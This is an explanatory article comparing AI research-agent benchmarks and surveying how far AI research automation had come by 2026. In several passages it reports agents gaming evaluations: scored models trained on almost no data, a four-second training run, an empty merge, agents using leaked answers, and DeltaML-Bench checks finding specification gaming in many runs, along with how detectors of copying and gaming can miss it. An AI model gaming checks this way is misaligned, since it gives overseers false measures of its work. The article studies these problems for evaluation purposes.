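The competition organisers, Saroufim and colleagues, required the leading teams to submit all their training code, and one organiser reran it to check that the results were reproducible and that nobody had cheated. Kenney reports no equivalent check.

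### What holds up

BabyLM is the most convincing of the seven tasks as a test of research. The best agent scored far below even a simple baseline from the organisers, so there is plenty of room for improvement. The human results also suggest that research can raise scores. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, combined training a language model to predict the next word with training it to fill in missing words. Across that year's entries, Mueller and colleagues found higher scores among teams that changed the training objective, the model design or the data. Scores also rose with computing power, but MLRB limits that advantage by giving every agent the same processor and time.

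A high score on LLM Efficiency would be weaker evidence of research ability. The leading human teams there used standard open-source software instead of writing their own fine-tuning code. They mostly picked a strong base model, adjusted settings and selected data carefully. This is skilled work, and AI developers need a lot of it, but an agent could do it well without having a new idea.

The agents also did some real engineering, which a question-answering test would not have measured. In its best Edge LLM Training run, Claude built a model with about 82 million parameters and trained it for three passes over 500,000 examples.

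Kenney also published the prompts, the rules and the score of every run. Readers need these to spot the empty merge and to match the four-second training run to a line in the results. But he printed the log of only one of the 70 runs, so readers can't tell from the paper how many other scored models were trained on almost none of their data.

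## How does it compare with RE-Bench and MLE-bench, and what came after it?

MLRB is one of three benchmarks for AI research and engineering that came out in October and November 2024. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 Kaggle contests, and METR's RE-Bench uses seven purpose-built problems. Both compare agents with people, which MLRB doesn't do. Agents have improved so much since 2024 that neither MLE-bench nor RE-Bench now distinguishes well between the leading models.

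| | MLRB | MLE-bench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task source | Mostly machine-learning conference competitions | Kaggle contests | Problems written for the benchmark |
| Number of tasks | 7 | 75 | 7 |
| Starting material | Instructions and data; example code for one task | Instructions and data | A working but weak solution, and a program that scores attempts |
| Time per run | 24 hours | 24 hours | 8 hours per expert; various limits for agents |
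| Hardware | One A100 (40 GB) | One A10 (24 GB) | H100s, the number depending on the task |
| Human comparison | None | The contest's leaderboard | 71 attempts by 61 experts |
| Score | Test result of the submitted model | Share of attempts that win a medal | 0 for the starting solution, 1 for a strong reference solution |

### RE-Bench

Each RE-Bench environment is a small research-engineering problem. In one, the agent must make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its output. In another, it writes a kernel, a low-level program for a graphics processor. In a third, it must predict good settings for a large training run from small experiments.

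Wijk and colleagues put all seven on one scale:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

In RE-Bench, an attempt that makes no progress scores 0, one that matches METR's reference solution scores 1, and a better one can score more than 1. A score like 0.4 therefore has a clear meaning, which MLRB's raw test results lack.

The experts worked on the same problems for eight hours at a time, making some progress in 82% of their attempts and matching or beating the reference solution in 24%. Whether they outscored the agents depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

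The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained less from extra time than people did. A benchmark with a single time limit, such as MLRB's 24 hours, can't show this difference, even with human scores.

### MLE-bench

OpenAI's researchers screened 586 contests by hand and picked 75. They judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the 75 in under two hours, not counting the time to train models. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and the remaining 15 would take longer. The contests include sorting photographs, recognising sounds and predicting the properties of molecules, whereas every MLRB task is about language models.

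The agent submits a file of predictions, and the grader calculates where it would have placed on the contest's final human leaderboard. The grader awards medals by Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams. With fewer than 100 teams, bronze goes to the top 40%, silver to the top 20% and gold to the top 10%. With 1,000 or more, bronze goes to the top 10%, silver to the top 5%, and gold to the top ten plus one place for every 500 teams. In a contest with 2,000 teams, an agent would need to reach the top 200 for bronze and the top 14 for gold.

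The best agent in the original MLE-bench study won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. It used OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle contests. In the same scaffold, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6%. The difference between those two is within the margin of error, so Claude did not have the clear lead over GPT-4o that it had in MLRB.

The scaffold mattered more. In two general-purpose scaffolds, GPT-4o won medals in only 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts. *MLE-bench* reports that agents in those scaffolds tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out. MLRB's scaffold had no such mechanism, which may explain some of its low scores.

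OpenAI also measured how much repeated attempts help. For a contest that an agent has tried n times, winning a medal c times, the estimated chance of at least one medal in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b attempts from a. Averaged over all the contests, o1-preview's figure rose from 16.9% for one attempt to 34.1% for eight.

MLE-bench compares agents with humans less strictly than RE-Bench does. Kaggle entrants didn't work under a 24-hour limit, and many competed years ago with older methods. OpenAI also had to make new test sets for many contests because Kaggle doesn't always release the originals. But the leaderboards record the results of many motivated competitors, far more than the 61 experts RE-Bench tested.

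MLE-bench has better protection against copying than MLRB. Agents may not look up solutions online, and a program compares their code with the 50 leading public notebooks for each contest. OpenAI disqualifies any attempt more than 60% similar to one of them. The comparison can't catch a model that learned a winning method in training and writes it in different code.

MLRB tests whether an agent can build a whole language-model training project from a short brief, which the other two benchmarks mostly leave out. RE-Bench provides working code from the start, and no MLE-bench task requires building a general language model.

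### Where the two stand in 2026

The best agents now win medals in more than 70% of MLE-bench contests. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists three that scored 70.2% or 70.7% in 24 hours. One used Claude Opus 4.7, another used a DeepSeek model, and the third, the paper's own agent, mainly used Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash. Given 48 hours, the paper's agent won medals in 57 of the 75 contests, or 76.0%.

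Three agents with very different models tied, so scores on the benchmark now seem to depend at least as much on the scaffold as on the model. The comparison is rough because the teams used different hardware, and Chen and colleagues ran their agent only once per time limit. Their list also has no results for the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

Some of the contests are also faulty. In one, agents must predict whether a request for free pizza succeeded, and a field in the data names the person who gave the pizza. In April 2026, the top score on the *MLE-bench* leaderboard was 77.8%, from an agent whose developers acknowledged using leaked answers of this kind. The best score not flagged for using leaked answers was 61.3%.

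Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026), a study of how to predict the results of machine-learning experiments, gives the example of a contest to spot cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 teams have a perfect score of 1.0 and a submission that scores 0.99996 earns no medal. The study instead ranks agents by the share of human entries they beat, which sometimes reverses the order based on gold medals.

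According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI kept the most informative MLE-bench tasks and replaced the rest with contests from 2025 and 2026, for a total of 72. It now scores each solution by its rank among strong AI-generated solutions. This removes the medal thresholds, but also the direct comparison with people.

RE-Bench is also close to its ceiling, at least when each run is scored as a success or a failure, as in METR's published logs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates from those logs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 97% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62% and GPT-5 in 38%. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 8% and 9%, and GPT-4o never succeeded.

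A model better than Opus 4.6 could gain at most three points on this measure. RE-Bench's original continuous score might still show differences, because a solution can beat the reference by any margin. General ability also doesn't explain the uneven pass rates. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 35% and 25%, lower than the older GPT-5.

MLRB has no comparable series of results. OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-6 Astra include the revised MLE-bench but not MLRB. Kenney and his colleagues cite MLRB in their 2026 paper on DeltaML-Bench but do not report a new run of it.

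### MLRC-Bench

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) took Kenney's idea of using conference competitions and added a comparison with humans in the confusingly similarly named *MLRC-BENCH*. Like MLRB, it has seven competitions, and LLM Merging is in both. The others include predicting rainfall from satellite data, recommending products, and machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data). They wanted more variety than in RE-Bench, where by their count six of the seven tasks concern language modelling.

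*MLR-Bench: Evaluating AI Agents on Open-Ended Machine Learning Research* is a third benchmark, distinct from MLRC-Bench. It gives agents research topics to explore instead of a competition score to raise.

In MLRC-Bench, the agent starts from the organisers' baseline code and tries to devise a better method. Its score is the share of the gap it closes between that baseline and the best human entry:

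score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (top human − baseline)

The best agent in the original study, which used Google's gemini-exp-1206, closed 9.3% of the gap on average. Each result was the best of eight trials, most of them limited to five hours. Its scores on the individual tasks were very uneven:

(43.1 + 12.9 + 5.6 + 5.0 + 0.1 − 0.5 − 1.1) / 7 = 9.3

Rainfall prediction supplies about two thirds of the total. On the other six tasks, the agent closed 3.7% of the gap on average.

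One very low score can also drag down an agent's average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best or joint-best score on four tasks, but its −94.7 on machine unlearning brought its average down to −5.2. If negative scores counted as zero, it would nearly tie with Gemini, averaging 9.0 to Gemini's 9.5.

Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o ideas from top human entries and research papers, and its average fell from 5.4 to 3.5. The drop could be chance, but nothing suggested that the agent lacked only good ideas. It also had trouble turning ideas into working methods.

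This design avoids several of MLRB's problems. Agents can't see the test data or change the evaluation code, and an agent that submits the baseline unchanged scores zero. Because agents get starter code, their scores also depend less on whether they can get an ordinary training job running. But the human entrants had far more than five hours, so 9.3% doesn't show how an agent compares with a person given the same time.

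### DeltaML-Bench

Kenney's successor to MLRB, published in August 2026, uses research papers instead of competitions. The agent gets a paper with its code, dataset and published result, and must beat that result. Moukpe and colleagues started with about 380 papers published after January 2024 and kept 48 whose code a person could get running within 15 to 20 minutes. Nearly half are about computer vision, and only one is about language.

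They tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, on one H100 processor. In six-hour runs, GPT-5's success rate was 33.9% with the group's own scaffold and 9.4% with the standard one. In twelve-hour runs with the group's scaffold, it was 49.0%.

Each task had 24 hours in total, so the agent made either four six-hour attempts or two twelve-hour ones. GPT-5 beat the published result at least once on 30 tasks with four attempts and on 27 with two. Because the length and number of runs changed together, the experiment can't show how much the extra time helped. Claude's success rate in the group's scaffold fell from 30.2% in the six-hour runs to 19.8% in the twelve-hour runs, where it stopped after an average of only 0.8 hours.

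The most useful addition is a set of checks for specification gaming, where an agent raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One program looks for results typed directly into the code. Another checks that the agent saved a model and that the training logs show a minimum amount of work. A language model then reads the code and the record of the run to look for subtler tricks.

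MLRB's four-second BabyLM run processed six batches of data, fewer than DeltaML-Bench's minimum, which ranges from 10 to 200 depending on the task.

With the standard scaffold, the checks found gaming in 33.3% of Claude's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs. For GPT-5, the rates were 10.9% and 9.4%. The checks found no gaming with the group's own scaffold.

Moukpe and colleagues warn against concluding that their scaffold prevents cheating. They didn't remove its components one by one to see which mattered, and they didn't measure how often the checks miss gaming or flag honest work. Another reason for caution is that the group designed both the scaffold and the checks. The optional code-reading check also uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, which are older and weaker than the agents they audited.

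DeltaML-Bench uses published results as its baseline, which is much firmer than MLRB's repaired single-prompt code, and its 48 tasks give a broader picture than MLRB's seven. But it still has no scores from people who attempted the same tasks in the same time. It also doesn't assess whether an improvement is new or interesting, so a gain from careful tuning of settings counts as much as the same gain from a better method.

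Any gain also counts as a success, however small. Retraining the same model with a different random start can be enough to slightly beat a published figure. By contrast, a few large gains dominate the average improvement. In every combination of model, scaffold and time limit, the five best tasks supplied at least 58% of the total improvement.

### What AI research agents can do now

Some newer benchmarks still separate the leading models. PostTrainBench, the closest of them to MLRB's LLM Efficiency task, asks an agent to improve a base model on a chosen test. It combines four base models with seven tests, including mathematics, coding and medical dialogue. In the results Chen and colleagues collected, agents had ten hours on one H100. Claude Fable 5 averaged 41.8, GPT-5.6 Sol 36.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 22.0. All three scored below the human baseline of 51.1, which is the average for the versions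 that the base models' own developers had trained to follow instructions.

The top scores on *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks that includes machine learning, are also well below 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%. Astra uses 95% of its allotted time on average, but some other models still stop early.

AI companies also test agents on tasks from their own research. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test on 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement.

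OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI published a more detailed study on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI was measuring its own agents, but the tasks are much closer to daily research than a Kaggle contest is.

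Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents try to match a recent human invention they have never seen, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of the technique's performance gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covers only this one invention so far, and agents might do better or worse on others.
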